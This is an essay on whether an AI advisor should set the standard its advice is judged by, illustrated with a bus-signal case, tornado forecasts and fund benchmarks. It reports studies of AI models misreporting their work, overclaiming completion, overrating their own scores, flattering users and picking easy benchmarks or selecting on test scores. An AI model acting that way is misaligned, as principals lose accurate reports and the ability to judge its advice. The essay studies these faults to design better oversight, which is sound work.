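# Should an AI advisor choose the standard by which its advice is judged?

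## What has to be settled before advice can be judged

An AI advisor is a system, usually built on a large language model, that recommends actions and predicts their results. Its principal is the person or body that asks for the advice and decides what to do. Judging the advice requires a standard, which covers everything that determines whether advice counts as good: what to observe, when to observe it, which value means success, and who decides. An advisor can help write the standard, but it can also tilt the standard in its own favour, even without intending to.

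In an invented case, a city asks an AI advisor whether to re-time the traffic signals at 40 junctions. Buses that pass through them run 6.0 minutes late on average. The advisor recommends the change and gives an 80% chance that the average delay will be 5.0 minutes or less by 30 June. The city re-times the signals, and in early July an engineer in its traffic office calculates that the average delay for June was 4.8 minutes.

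The advice succeeded on the engineer's reading, but that reading has eight parts, and the advisor's sentence fixed only some of them. The goal is what the city ultimately wants. The measure is the quantity it observes, and the target is the value of the measure that counts as success. The cases are the buses, places and days that count. The baseline is what the city compares the result with. There is also a deadline. The resolver is the person, body or program that applies stated rules to decide what happened, and its decision is called the resolution. The last part is the formula that turns the forecast and outcome into a score. Each row below changes only one part.

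| Part | The engineer's reading | One change | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | Bus passengers lose less time | Everyone who crosses the junctions loses less time | Failure: each day 30,000 passengers save 1.2 minutes each, but 120,000 pedestrians wait 20 seconds longer, a net loss of 4,000 minutes |
| Measure | Lateness averaged over all stops | Lateness at the last stop | Failure: 5.4 minutes |
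| Target | 5.0 minutes or less | 4.5 minutes or less | Failure: 4.8 is too high |
| Cases | Buses through the 40 junctions | Also buses through 20 neighbouring junctions, where queues have grown | Failure: 5.2 minutes |
| Baseline | The 6.0 minutes before the change | Similar junctions that the city left alone | Failure: delay fell to 4.8 minutes there too, because roadworks ended |
| Deadline | 30 June, using the June average | 31 May, using the May average | Failure: 5.3 minutes |
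| Resolver | The traffic office, which ignores cancelled buses | An auditor, who counts a cancelled bus as late until the next one arrives | Failure: 5.1 minutes |
| Scoring formula | A point for putting more than 50% on what happened | The squared gap between the probability and the outcome, lower being better | Defeat: a rival that said 95% had tied on points, and now wins by 0.0025 to 0.04 |

In the baseline row, the forecast still comes true but the recommendation was worthless, so a city that checks only the forecast will miss the problem. In the resolver row, two honest people treated cancelled buses differently because no one had written a rule for them. The choice of formula also affects the advisor's incentive to be honest, since only some formulas, called proper scoring rules, give an advisor its best expected score for stating its true probability.

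Medical researchers know the problem well, because they have to say before a clinical trial what will count as the treatment working. In *Guidance for defining outcomes in clinical trials*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 3,424 outcomes from 225 trials and concluded that a complete definition has six elements: the concept of interest (depression, say), the specific measurement (a named questionnaire), the metric (the value on one date, or the change between two), any cutoff, whether each patient's value is a quantity or a category, and the time point. In one of their examples, the outcome was registered as a score on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, at weeks 0, 4, 8 and 12, and as many as 27 different results could fit that description. The six elements do not include a resolver, since Ying and colleagues treat the person who collects the data as a separate matter. It is harder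 to keep the two separate with an AI advisor, because the advisor may be the one collecting the data.

Boston provides a real version of the bus case. Since 2024 its engineers have taken advice on signal timing from Green Light, a Google system that infers how signals are working from the movements of phones. The City of Boston's *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program* (May 2025) reports average cuts of 13.5% in delay and 20% in unnecessary stops, with cuts in delay of up to 24% at some junctions and cuts in stops of "up to 33%" at certain congested ones. These figures can all be true. Axios' *One fix for Boston traffic jams?* (2025) reports the 13.5% as a reduction in traffic, which is a different measure because a junction can carry more cars with less delay. NewDEAL Leaders' *Boston Mayor Michelle Wu Announces the Expansion* repeats the 33% but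 omits the "up to" that limited it to the best cases.

In the Eno Center for Transportation's *Giving Boston the Green Light*, Jascha Franklin-Hodge, the city's former Chief of Streets, has since put the average cut in delay at 13%. He adds that engineers reversed the changes at about a third of locations, where the changes had not helped or had done harm. He does not say whether the 13% includes those locations. If it excludes them, and delay there did not fall on average, the average cut across all the locations where Boston tried the advice is closer to 9%.

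### Why a principal may want the advisor's help

A city could write the whole standard itself and keep the advisor out of it. Often the result would be a worse standard.

The advisor may know more than the city about what can be measured. Franklin-Hodge concedes that Boston, like many cities, has no robust automated way of its own to measure the effect of new timings quickly, and he counts Green Light's built-in reports among the reasons the project worked. The advisor may also know more about what is achievable. Google Research's *Green Light* page lists a study of real changes to signal plans in ten cities, with more than 9,900 junctions, in which many of the changes made delay worse. An advisor with records like that could tell the city whether 5.0 minutes is an ambitious target or an easy one, which few city officials could do.

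Language models are also good at finding gaps in definitions. In *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration*, Ying, Ninan and colleagues (2026) had human raters check 538 outcomes that investigators had registered before their trials began, and only 12.8% had complete definitions. An automated check built on models from 2024 and early 2025 caught 91% of the incomplete ones, and 98% of its warnings were correct. Checking a whole trial, including later changes to its outcomes, cost between $0.13 and $1.80. It would make sense to accept the same kind of help with a forecast about buses. But the models in this experiment had no stake in the definitions they checked, unlike an advisor whose own record depends on the definition.

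### How training by reward can bias an advisor

A language model is a program that uses billions of adjustable numbers to compute how likely each possible next piece of a text is. It writes by producing one piece after another. Developers first set the numbers by having the model predict enormous amounts of existing text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what its staff do next. They train the model on examples of ideal responses, and then they train it by reward. In reward training, the model receives a prompt and writes responses. Reward signals, which may come from people, programs or other models, give each response a rating. The developers then adjust the numbers so that highly rated responses become a little more likely and poorly rated ones a little less, and they repeat this process a great many times.

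Suppose the model produces two answers to the city's question in that loop. Both recommend the re-timing and give the same forecast, but one adds that the city has no reliable delay data for a third of the junctions. If raters tend to prefer the cleaner answer, each round makes the model a little less likely to include the caveat. Raters choose without waiting until 30 June to find out which answer was more useful, so the loop reinforces whatever looks good when they rate it.

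Something close to this happened in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, after adding a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI had not intended to make the model flattering, but the new version flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and the company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI believes, but does not claim to have shown experimentally, that the combined changes weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check, and that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

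Written criteria help less than one might hope. Developers increasingly have graders follow a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes models that learn to satisfy a criterion's literal wording but miss its meaning, for instance by giving long answers with little substance when the criterion asks for completeness. The survey attributes this mainly to ambiguous and underspecified criteria. A loosely worded standard for bus delay would have the same problem.

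Selection can produce a similar bias without any training. *Open science and modified funding lotteries* summarises an argument from the study of science: if careers depend on the number of publications, less rigorous work yields more of them, and successful scientists pass on their methods, then methods get worse even when no scientist changes behaviour strategically. Similarly, if a city tries ten advisors, lets each propose its own standard, and renews the one with the best record, it will tend to keep an advisor that proposes easy standards, even if all ten are sincere.

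How strong the bias is in current systems is a separate question, and most of the evidence comes from software work rather than advice to cities. In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt reported in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, that models often oversold unfinished work. He called this "apparent-success-seeking" and suspected that it came from poor grading of hard-to-check tasks in training rather than deliberate sabotage. His report was based mostly on his own experience with two models on unusually difficult tasks.

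In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents running on twelve models to review sets of files, then compared each final report with the log of what the agent had opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the report was misleading because it claimed a full review or did not disclose the gap. This comparison doesn't require guessing the agent's intent. The scenarios were deliberately demanding, so the percentages will not carry over to every task. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may rate a report that admits a gap below one that claims to be complete, but they did not test this. They also note that OpenAI had earlier tried to fix such false claims by rewarding honest admissions of failure, and that the later GPT-5.6 models were still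 misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete runs.

### Proposing, choosing and applying a standard

So the principal has good reason to want the advisor's knowledge but distrust its influence. Much of this conflict goes away once we separate three acts that people tend to confuse. Proposing a standard means suggesting candidate measures, targets, deadlines and so on. Choosing it means making one candidate binding. Applying it means deciding, once the results are in, whether the claim came true and what score it earns.

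Fama and Jensen (1983) drew a similar line for companies in *Separation of Ownership and Control*. They divided a decision into initiation (drawing up proposals), ratification (choosing among them), implementation, and monitoring (measuring performance and handing out rewards). They hypothesise that where the people making decisions do not bear most of the financial consequences, the organisations that survive give initiation and implementation to one set of people and ratification and monitoring to another. Initiation goes to whoever has the relevant knowledge, because detailed knowledge is costly to transfer. They allow an exception for a small firm whose owner makes the decisions, where one person can sensibly do everything because that person also pays for the mistakes. An AI advisor does not bear the consequences of its advice, so by this reasoning it may propose standards, but someone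 else should choose and apply one.

In *Beyond Self-Resolution*, Della Penna (2026) makes this argument about language models in particular. Advisors report, a principal decides, and an institution evaluates the advice. One prompt to one model can now do all three, which is convenient but makes it very hard to audit who influenced what. Della Penna wants the report to shape the decision, since that is the point of advice, but "it must not write its own answer key". Splitting the work into two model calls does not prevent this if the evaluating call relies on the advisor's own summary or on a rubric that the advisor's report can change.

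According to Google Research, Google's system in Boston picks the junctions, recommends the timings, measures the stops saved and issues an impact report two weeks after each change. City engineers decide whether to accept each recommendation. The city also brought in INRIX, a traffic analytics firm, to evaluate the results, so Google was not the only party applying the standard.

Among the three acts, direct evidence against the advisor is easiest to find for applying the standard. In *AgentTime* (2026), coding agents built on Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 estimated their own scores on programming tasks without seeing the official tests. They overrated themselves by 20 percentage points on average, and their estimates were only weakly related to their real scores on each task. On one task, two models each estimated about 70%, but their real scores were 7% and 14.5%. A city would learn very little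 from such an advisor's judgment of whether its own advice had worked.

An advisor with too much say over the standard can fail its principal in three ways. In the bus case, it can pick an easy measure, such as the number of junctions with new timings, which reaches 40 as soon as the engineers finish, even if bus delays don't improve. It can make a vague commitment, such as that service will be "noticeably better by summer", which no figure for June could refute. Or it can reinterpret the result later, for example by explaining, after delay comes out at 5.3 minutes, that the forecast never covered the week of the street festival.

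The usual remedy for an easy measure is a third-party standard, in which someone with no stake in the score sets the measure and decides the result. The principal can counter vagueness by demanding a claim with a number, a date and a probability, and grading it with a proper scoring rule. Preregistration guards against reinterpretation by having the parties record and date the claims, measures and decision rules before anyone can know the result. A city needs more than one of these remedies, because even a preregistered forecast that engineers will re-time 40 junctions gives no information about buses.

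## Choosing the measure, and how an advisor can pick an easy one

Suppose the new signal timings do nothing for the buses, and the city has five ways to check: average lateness over all stops, lateness at the last stop, average speed, the share of trips that finish within five minutes of the timetable, and the number of complaints. Weather, roadworks and luck still change all five from month to month. Say each has a 20% chance of looking like a success in June. If the city picks one in May, without knowing which is likely to change, the worthless advice passes 20% of the time. If the advisor picks after seeing the June figures, the advice fails only when all five look bad. If the measures are independent, the chance of that is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the advice passes 67% of the time. With ten measures it would pass 89% of the time. To bring the rate for five measures back to 20%, the city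 would have to make each target so strict that luck alone would meet it only 4.4% of the time.

Measures of the same bus service overlap, which usually lowers the 67%. If all five always rose and fell together, choosing among them would make no difference. But an advisor that draws up the list can pick measures that have little to do with each other, such as speed and complaints.

An advisor can also pick an easy measure early, if it knows more than the city about how the measures behave. For example, lateness at the last stop might fall every June because the university term has ended. An advisor that knows this can choose that measure in May, forecast an improvement and be right whatever effect the signals have.

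Finance has a well-documented case of rules being chosen for their past results. A "smart beta" index follows a rule for picking shares, such as buying the cheapest ones, and a provider can test many rules on old prices before launching a fund that follows one. *Smart Beta Mirage* found that these indexes returned about 3% more than the market on paper before their funds were available, and about 0.5% to 1% less than the market afterwards. The study tested several innocent explanations, including changes in market conditions, but they did not account for the drop. It found strong evidence that providers had searched the old data for rules that happened to do well. The same kind of selection can inflate the results of an advisor that picks which questions to forecast, or of a model that writes the rubric for its own answers.

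### Finley's tornado forecasts

Sometimes the most natural measure is already an easy one. In 1884 John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps began issuing routine tornado forecasts for 18 regions of the country. The US National Weather Service's history *The Start of Tornado Forecasts* counts 2,803 forecasts, of which 100 called for tornadoes. Finley claimed that between 95.6% and 98.6% of his forecasts were accurate. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) explains that this index was the percentage of all forecasts, tornado or no tornado, that proved correct.

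Of Finley's 100 tornado forecasts, 28 came true. Another 23 tornadoes occurred where he had forecast none, and his other 2,680 forecasts of no tornado were right. He was correct in 2,708 of 2,803 forecasts, or 96.6%. Someone who forecast "no tornado" every time would have been wrong only about the 51 tornadoes that occurred and would have scored 98.2%, but other measures rank Finley's forecasts higher.

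| Measure | Finley | Always "no tornado" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasts that were correct | 96.6% | 98.2% |
| Tornadoes that the forecasts caught | 55% | 0% |
| Tornado forecasts that came true | 28% | None to count |
| Heidke skill score | 36% | 0% |
| Hanssen and Kuipers score | 52% | 0% |

The last two scores come from CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page by Australian weather researchers. The Heidke score measures how much better the forecasts were than chance. Someone who scattered 100 tornado forecasts at random would have got about 2,656 forecasts right. Finley got 52 more right, out of a possible 147, which gives him a score of 36%. The Hanssen and Kuipers score is the share of tornadoes the forecaster caught (55% for Finley) minus the share of quiet cases that drew a false alarm (just under 3%). So Finley had real skill, but the percentage correct doesn't show it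 because quiet cases outnumber tornadoes by 54 to 1.

Which measure a principal should prefer depends on what the forecasts are for. Compared with issuing no warnings, Finley's forecasts gave notice of 28 tornadoes but raised 72 false alarms. They were therefore worth having if the benefit of notice of one tornado is more than about 2.6 times the harm of one false alarm, which most people in a tornado's path would accept. Percentage correct treats a missed tornado and a false alarm as equally bad. If a developer used it to reward an advisor on rare events, it would push the advisor towards never warning anyone.

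### A test that the advisor designs and reports honestly

An advisor can benefit from choosing the measure even when it cannot predict the result and reports it truthfully. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, showed this with a prosecutor who always wants a conviction and a judge who wants to convict only the guilty. The prosecutor chooses what investigation to run and must by law report the findings in full. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, yet the best investigation for the prosecutor gets 60% of all defendants convicted.

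The same numbers apply to an advisor that gains whenever the city approves a signal plan. Suppose 30 of 100 plans would help the buses, but no one knows which. For the city, approving a useless plan is as bad as rejecting a useful one, so it approves any plan with at least a 50% chance of helping. Without a test, each plan has a 30% chance, so the city rejects them all.

Now the advisor picks a test that all 30 useful plans pass, along with 30 of the 70 useless ones. Half of the 60 plans that pass are useful, so each has a 50% chance of helping, and the city approves them all. If the test let through any more useless plans, a plan that passed would have less than a 50% chance of helping, and the city would approve nothing. A stricter test would get the advisor fewer approvals.

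| Test | Plans the city approves | Decisions the city gets right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 70 |
| A perfect test | 30 | 100 |
| The advisor's choice | 60 | 70 |
| The advisor's choice if the city will also run a weak check of its own | 50 | 80 |

Under the advisor's test, the city makes the same number of right decisions as it would with no test. Nobody has lied to the city, and it may know why the advisor chose that test.

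In the model, the judge knows the 30% figure and how often useful and useless plans pass the test, combines them correctly using Bayes' rule, and sees every result. If the odds are exactly even, the judge approves. The advisor can design any test but cannot hide or alter the result, and it knows no more than the city about which plans are useful. Later work has relaxed some of these assumptions. In *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025), for example, the judge knows the prior probability of guilt but the prosecutor does not.

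A real city probably knows less than this judge, so it can do worse. If it hears that a plan passed and doesn't ask how easily useless plans pass, the advisor can choose a test that every plan passes and get all 100 approved. The city needs to know what result the measure would probably give if the advice were worthless. In the bus case, few officials could predict that result for any of the five measures above, although the advisor might be able to.

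Two defences also follow from the model. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that even a little extra information would help the judge after a pass, because the judge is then only just willing to approve. Suppose the city can run a rough check that is right 60% of the time. If a plan that passes the advisor's test has only a 50% chance of being useful, a bad result on the check lowers that chance to 40% and the city rejects the plan. An advisor that expects the check does better with a stricter test that lets through only 20 useless plans. A plan that passes then has a 60% chance of being useful, and a bad result lowers it only to 50%, so the city still approves. The check never overturns a pass, but the city makes ten more right decisions because the advisor chose a stricter test.

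The other defence is to avoid an all-or-nothing decision. Suppose the city re-timed a share of the junctions equal to the probability, after the test, that the plan would help. The average share would be 30% under any test, because honest evidence can raise or lower that probability but doesn't change its average. An advisor that wanted as many re-timed junctions as possible would therefore gain nothing by choosing the test. A partial rollout does have disadvantages when a plan is clearly good.

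### AI systems that choose their own tests

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, ran some of the most direct experiments on whether AI systems pick easy measures. They studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems in which language models carry out a machine-learning project from idea to finished paper. The models in these systems are now more than a year old.

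Machine-learning researchers test a method on benchmarks, which are shared sets of problems with known answers. A system might pick a popular benchmark for its reputation, so Luo and colleagues invented a task that could not have been in the training data. Each problem is a row of coloured shapes, and the method has to work out whether the row obeys a hidden rule, such as containing exactly three triangles. They made 20 benchmarks of steadily increasing difficulty by complicating the rule, adding symbols or lengthening the rows. They gave the benchmarks random five-letter names, shuffled the list for every run and asked the system to choose four. In one condition the system also saw a "state of the art" score for each benchmark, which the researchers had set higher for the easier ones. In the other it saw no scores.

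The AI Scientist v2 wrote 1,000 research ideas in each condition, and roughly a third of them named specific benchmarks. Without the scores, 18.0% of its benchmark choices came from the easiest of five tiers and 23.3% from the hardest, which is consistent with choosing at random. With the scores, 47.1% came from the easiest tier and 15.9% from the hardest.

Agent Laboratory showed no preference for easy or hard benchmarks, but it usually took the first four on the list. It did so in 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice, and in 79.6% without the scores. Because the researchers had shuffled the list, this habit did not favour easy benchmarks, but it would have if someone had listed the easy ones first.

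Another experiment came closer to testing for intent. Luo and colleagues defined two equally valid measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to rows with many different shapes and the other to rows with many different colours. They mislabelled some of the test problems so that one measure or the other came out lower. A system could have made its results look better by reporting only the higher one. When the instructions mentioned the shape measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it was the lower of the two. When the colour measure came first, it usually reported both. In three runs it reported only the higher measure, but with ten runs per setting that could easily be chance. The AI Scientist v2 reported both measures in 22 of 40 runs and neither in 16, where it used substitutes such as training loss or measures of its own.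 Luo and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate misuse, but they found that the choice of measure was often arbitrary.

The systems sometimes changed the cases as well. In an experiment meant to catch them training on the test data, the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test answers, so a method that hadn't trained on them should not have scored much above 80% or 70%. Neither system seems to have trained on the test data. But The AI Scientist v2 replaced the data in five of its 20 runs, using either a smaller sample or problems it had made up, and three of those runs reported scores of 100%. The finished papers did not always mention the substitution.

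The clearest bias came from how the systems select results. Researchers normally fit a method on training data, adjust it on validation data and keep the test data for one final check. Luo and colleagues took five finished experiments at a time, ranked from best to worst on all three sets of data, and then swapped only the test scores so that the best experiment had the worst test score and the worst experiment had the best. A system that followed normal practice would have kept choosing the same experiment. The AI Scientist v2 never chose the experiment with the worst training and validation results before the swap, but chose it 49.0% of the time afterward. For Agent Laboratory, the figure rose from 1.0% to 10.0%. Each figure comes from 200 trials.

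These experiments are good evidence about causes. The prompts in the benchmark experiment differed in whether they mentioned the scores, so the scores must have shifted The AI Scientist v2 towards easier benchmarks. In the selection experiment only the test scores changed, so they must have caused the change in what was selected. Neither result requires an intention to deceive. The selection step had access to the test scores because people had built it that way. In the benchmark experiment, the instructions told the system to justify its choice by how the benchmarks "align with your algorithm's strengths", which comes close to asking for favourable ones. The same instructions asked it to improve on the state-of-the-art scores. Since high scores are harder to beat, a system scheming for an impressive victory might well have picked the hard benchmarks.

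Knowing the cause is often more useful to a principal than knowing the advisor's intent, because the cause suggests what to change. A city can hide past values while the advisor compares measures, shuffle the list, and keep the June figures from whoever is still choosing. It can do all of this without knowing whether the advisor meant harm.

Luo and colleagues also tested whether an auditor could spot such faults afterwards. For each of four faults, they assembled 200 projects, half with the fault (sometimes planted by hand) and half without, and had a separate language model judge them. The model was right 51% of the time when it saw only the finished paper, about the same as guessing, and 74% of the time when it also saw the logs and code. With the logs and code, it caught 87% of the projects with badly chosen benchmarks, but it also wrongly flagged 42% of the sound ones. A stronger auditor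 might do better now, but any auditor would have little to work with if a paper reported four benchmarks and left out the other 16.

### Funds that name their own baseline

Mutual funds show what people do when they choose their own standard and money depends on it. In the United States, a fund names its own benchmark, the market index that investors compare its returns with.

Sensoy (2009), in *Performance evaluation and self-designated benchmark indexes in the mutual fund industry*, found that almost a third of actively managed, diversified US share funds named an index that did not match what they bought, such as an index of large companies for a fund that held small ones. Investors still put more money into funds that beat these indexes, even after Sensoy accounted for performance against measures that fitted the funds better. Cremers, Fulkerson and Riley (2021), in *Benchmark Discrepancies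 and Mutual Fund Performance Evaluation*, found that funds with the wrong index tended to be riskier than it implied. On average, these funds beat the index they named but trailed the one that best matched their holdings. Riskier investments tend to earn more over long periods, so a risky fund can look skilful when compared with a safer index.

Funds can also change the index later. Mullally and Rossi (2025), in *Moving the Goalposts?*, collected these changes by hand from funds' prospectuses. In their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *How Mutual Funds Change Benchmarks to Manipulate Performance* (2022), they report that 1,050 of 2,870 funds changed index at least once between 2006 and 2018. The rules let a fund compare its past returns with the new index and required it to keep disclosing the old one for only a year. Compared with the indexes already in use, the added ones had returned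 0.83% less over the previous year, 2.39% less over five years and 4.81% less over ten. So a fund that had trailed its old index by 1% over five years could, with a typical change, show a lead of more than 1% on the same returns.

The case for intent is much stronger here than in the AI experiments. The funds most likely to change index had performed poorly, charged high fees or sold through brokers, and the new indexes had lower past returns than any comparison group Mullally and Rossi could construct. Over the next five years, funds that had changed index attracted $70 million more than funds that had not. Intent is still an inference from this pattern, and some changes are legitimate, since a fund may have changed its strategy or be correcting an old mismatch. But the managers had a motive to make their funds' past performance look better, and the changes tended to do so.

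Bond funds are a more mixed case. *Credit Where It's Not Due* finds that active bond funds beat the indexes they named by 3% over three years, entirely because of the choice of index. They underperformed better-matched indexes, so the 3% would have misled an investor who relied on it, whether or not the mismatch was strategic. Part of the mismatch comes from the industry's habit of using one popular index, the Bloomberg U.S. Aggregate, which resembles Agent Laboratory's habit of taking whatever came first. The study also finds that funds change index strategically, though they seldom change it.

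### A procedure for choosing the measure

The city can write down its goal before anyone suggests a measure. "Bus passengers lose less time" is enough. If the city starts with its existing data or the advisor's suggestions, it may end up with a goal that happens to fit them.

Then the city lists candidate measures. The advisor can suggest some, and someone who gains nothing from the advisor's success, such as the bus operator's scheduling staff, should suggest others. For each candidate, the city asks how the measure could improve while passengers lost as much time as before. The advisor is a good source of answers here too, particularly about measures a rival has proposed.

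| Candidate | How it could mislead | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of junctions with new timings | It reaches 40 when the engineers finish | Reject |
| Bus speed through the 40 junctions | Queues may move to the next junctions along | Reject |
| Lateness at the last stop | The timetable may leave spare minutes near the end of the route | Reject |
| Total travel time of all passengers | It fits the goal best, but the city has no passenger counts for most stops | Reject for now |
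| Lateness averaged over all stops | The operator may cancel late buses or put extra minutes in the timetable | Keep, using the old timetable and counting a cancelled bus as late until the next one arrives |

The city should keep the whole table, including who proposed each candidate and whether anyone had already seen results for it. A later reader who finds only the last row cannot tell whether it was the only measure anyone considered or the best-looking of 20. The rejected measures are also worth calculating in July wherever the data exist. If lateness over all stops improved but speed and lateness at the last stop did not, the city has reason to doubt its success. An advisor could still abuse the process by trying out measures privately and proposing only the promising ones. Logs of the advisor's work would help with that, as they helped the auditor in the experiments by Luo and colleagues.

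The next step is to choose a baseline, which means trading off how hard it is to manipulate against how well it fits the case. US regulators have moved towards baselines that are harder to manipulate. Since July 2024, every fund has had to show its returns against an index of the overall market, and the SEC's *Tailored Shareholder Reports Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) notes that indexes limited to "growth", "value" or smaller companies do not qualify. The fund industry's trade association, the ICI, objects in *What the Tailored Shareholder Report Rules Get Right—and What They Miss* that a comparison with the whole market is often irrelevant for, for example, a fund that buys only energy shares. It reports that more than 90% of the fund groups it surveyed had added broad indexes just to comply, and kept their old ones.

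China's regulator has put more weight on how well a benchmark fits the fund. According to Huxiu's *第二批公募基金业绩比较基准调整全面铺开 近百家机构上千只产品参与* (2026), a guideline in force since March 2026 has led more than a thousand funds to announce new indexes that match what they hold. The principle is to adjust the index rather than the holdings. That should make the comparison more meaningful, although an index chosen to follow the fund's own choices is a less demanding standard.

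A city can use both kinds of baseline. One can be the same for every advisor and every question, such as a forecast that June will look like last month. The other can fit the case, and here it would be a group of similar junctions that the city leaves alone. Someone other than the advisor would choose the group. If roadworks ended in June, only the second baseline would stop the city from crediting the advice with the improvement.

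Finally, the city should measure whatever the advice is most likely to damage. For signal timings that is probably the wait for pedestrians, and the city can set a limit on the extra wait when it sets the target. With four times as many pedestrians as bus passengers, an extra wait of 15 seconds each would cancel the gain from cutting average delay to 5.0 minutes, so a city that values everyone's time equally should set the limit below 15 seconds.

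## Turning advice into claims that can be checked

A good measure is little use if the advisor never commits to a value for it. Suppose the advisor writes, "The new timings should improve traffic flow once drivers adapt, provided conditions stay broadly normal, though some routes may see little change." No figure for June could contradict this. "Should" and "may" allow for any outcome. "Improve" has no number, so a fall from 6.0 minutes to 5.9 would count. "Once drivers adapt" has no date, so the advisor can respond to a bad June by saying that drivers need longer. "Traffic flow" could mean the speed of cars, the number of cars or the lateness of buses, and at least one of these will probably look better. "Broadly normal" has no definition and nobody has agreed to check it, so any spell of rain can excuse a failure.

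*Edge Master Class 2015* (Tetlock, 2015) describes the same habit in well-known pundits. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who co-led a multi-year forecasting study, thinks these pundits have mastered "the art of appearing to go out on a limb". They describe a vivid scenario but leave out the conditions, the time frame and the likelihood, so no one can assess their accuracy. He considers this fairly rational, since the world often surprises people and vagueness protects a pundit's credibility. Reward training could produce the same habit in a language model without any such calculation, because raters may not notice that an answer could never turn out wrong.

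### How people read "likely"

An advisor that does give a likelihood may give it in words, and readers disagree widely about what the words mean. In March 1951 a US intelligence estimate concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that produced the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him a few days later what odds the board had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which jolted the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%.

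Kent drew up a table that tied five phrases to numbers. "Probable", for example, meant 75%, give or take about 12 points. Some colleagues, whom he called "poets", objected that the numbers gave language a bogus precision, and he gave up on an agreed vocabulary. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a CIA survey that found general agreement on "probable" but much disagreement on other terms. In a more recent poll, described in *Vague verbiage in forecasting*, people read "fair chance" as anything from 15% to 75%.

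Publishing a table does not solve the problem if readers ignore it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, defines "very unlikely" as less than 10%. Members of the public took it to mean 41% on average, according to Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014). *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) tested sentences from IPCC reports on 25 samples of people in 24 countries. In every sample, people read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.

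Putting a number in the sentence itself helps readers understand what probability the writer meant. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people statements from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers had meant. They measured how far each reader's range overlapped with the official range for the word. If the official range is 5–20% and a reader says 1–15%, the two share 10 of the 19 points they cover together, an overlap of 53%. The average overlap was 32% with words alone and 66% with the official range in brackets after the word. Putting the ranges behind a link or in a pop-up helped much less. Wintle and colleagues note that in the earlier IPCC work, people opened the linked table only one time in eight.

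Words can also convey more than a probability. The IPCC recommends "unlikely" over phrases such as "a small probability". In eight experiments with 4,150 people, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues found that readers took negative terms like "unlikely" as a sign of weaker scientific consensus (*Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*). An advisor that chooses the words can therefore make the same forecast seem more or less well supported.

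### Whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy

Language models interpret these words much as people do. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to turn 11 expressions of probability into numbers, ten times each. The averages were close to human norms except for "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people.

Using hedging words well is harder. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, had models answer questions with hedging words, then found the probability for each word that best predicted whether the answer was right. For GPT-4o on a set of science questions, "very likely" corresponded to 36%, although people take it to mean 85%. "I think" corresponded to 71%, so the weaker-sounding phrase was the better sign that an answer was right. GPT-4o is an old model, and the fitted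 values for rarely used words are unstable, so the exact figures matter less than the mismatch between what the words sound like and what they predict.

A model may use "probably" for a similar degree of confidence within one set of questions, but less consistently across different sets. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this on 13 models and 11 datasets. They asked each question repeatedly, used the share of answers that did not contradict the original one as the model's internal confidence, and averaged that confidence for each hedging word. Within one dataset, the averages predicted internal confidence on new questions with an error of 8 to 16 percentage points. Between datasets, the error was larger for every model, and for GPT-5 it rose from 11 points to 26. A city that had learned how confident an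 advisor is when it says "probably" about budgets therefore could not assume the word means the same about buses.

A model may pick a poor word even when it is given the probabilities. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models sets of 100 sampled probabilities and asked them to choose from seven IPCC-style terms. The models mostly gave the same word for the same input, but their words did not reliably rise and fall with the numbers, and supplying the summary statistics did not fix this. Most of the models were small, so the result is weaker evidence about the strongest ones.

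The obvious remedy is to require a number, but three studies from the autumn of 2026 found that the number can also be badly wrong. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked AI agents how confident they were in their answers. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) had models name the author of a piece of writing. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) had a model list 100 open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, state a probability for each, and then try them all.

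| Model and task | Average stated confidence | Actual success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, answering questions as an agent | About 98% | About 82% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, naming an author | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, naming an author | 14% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, naming an author | 43% | 5% |
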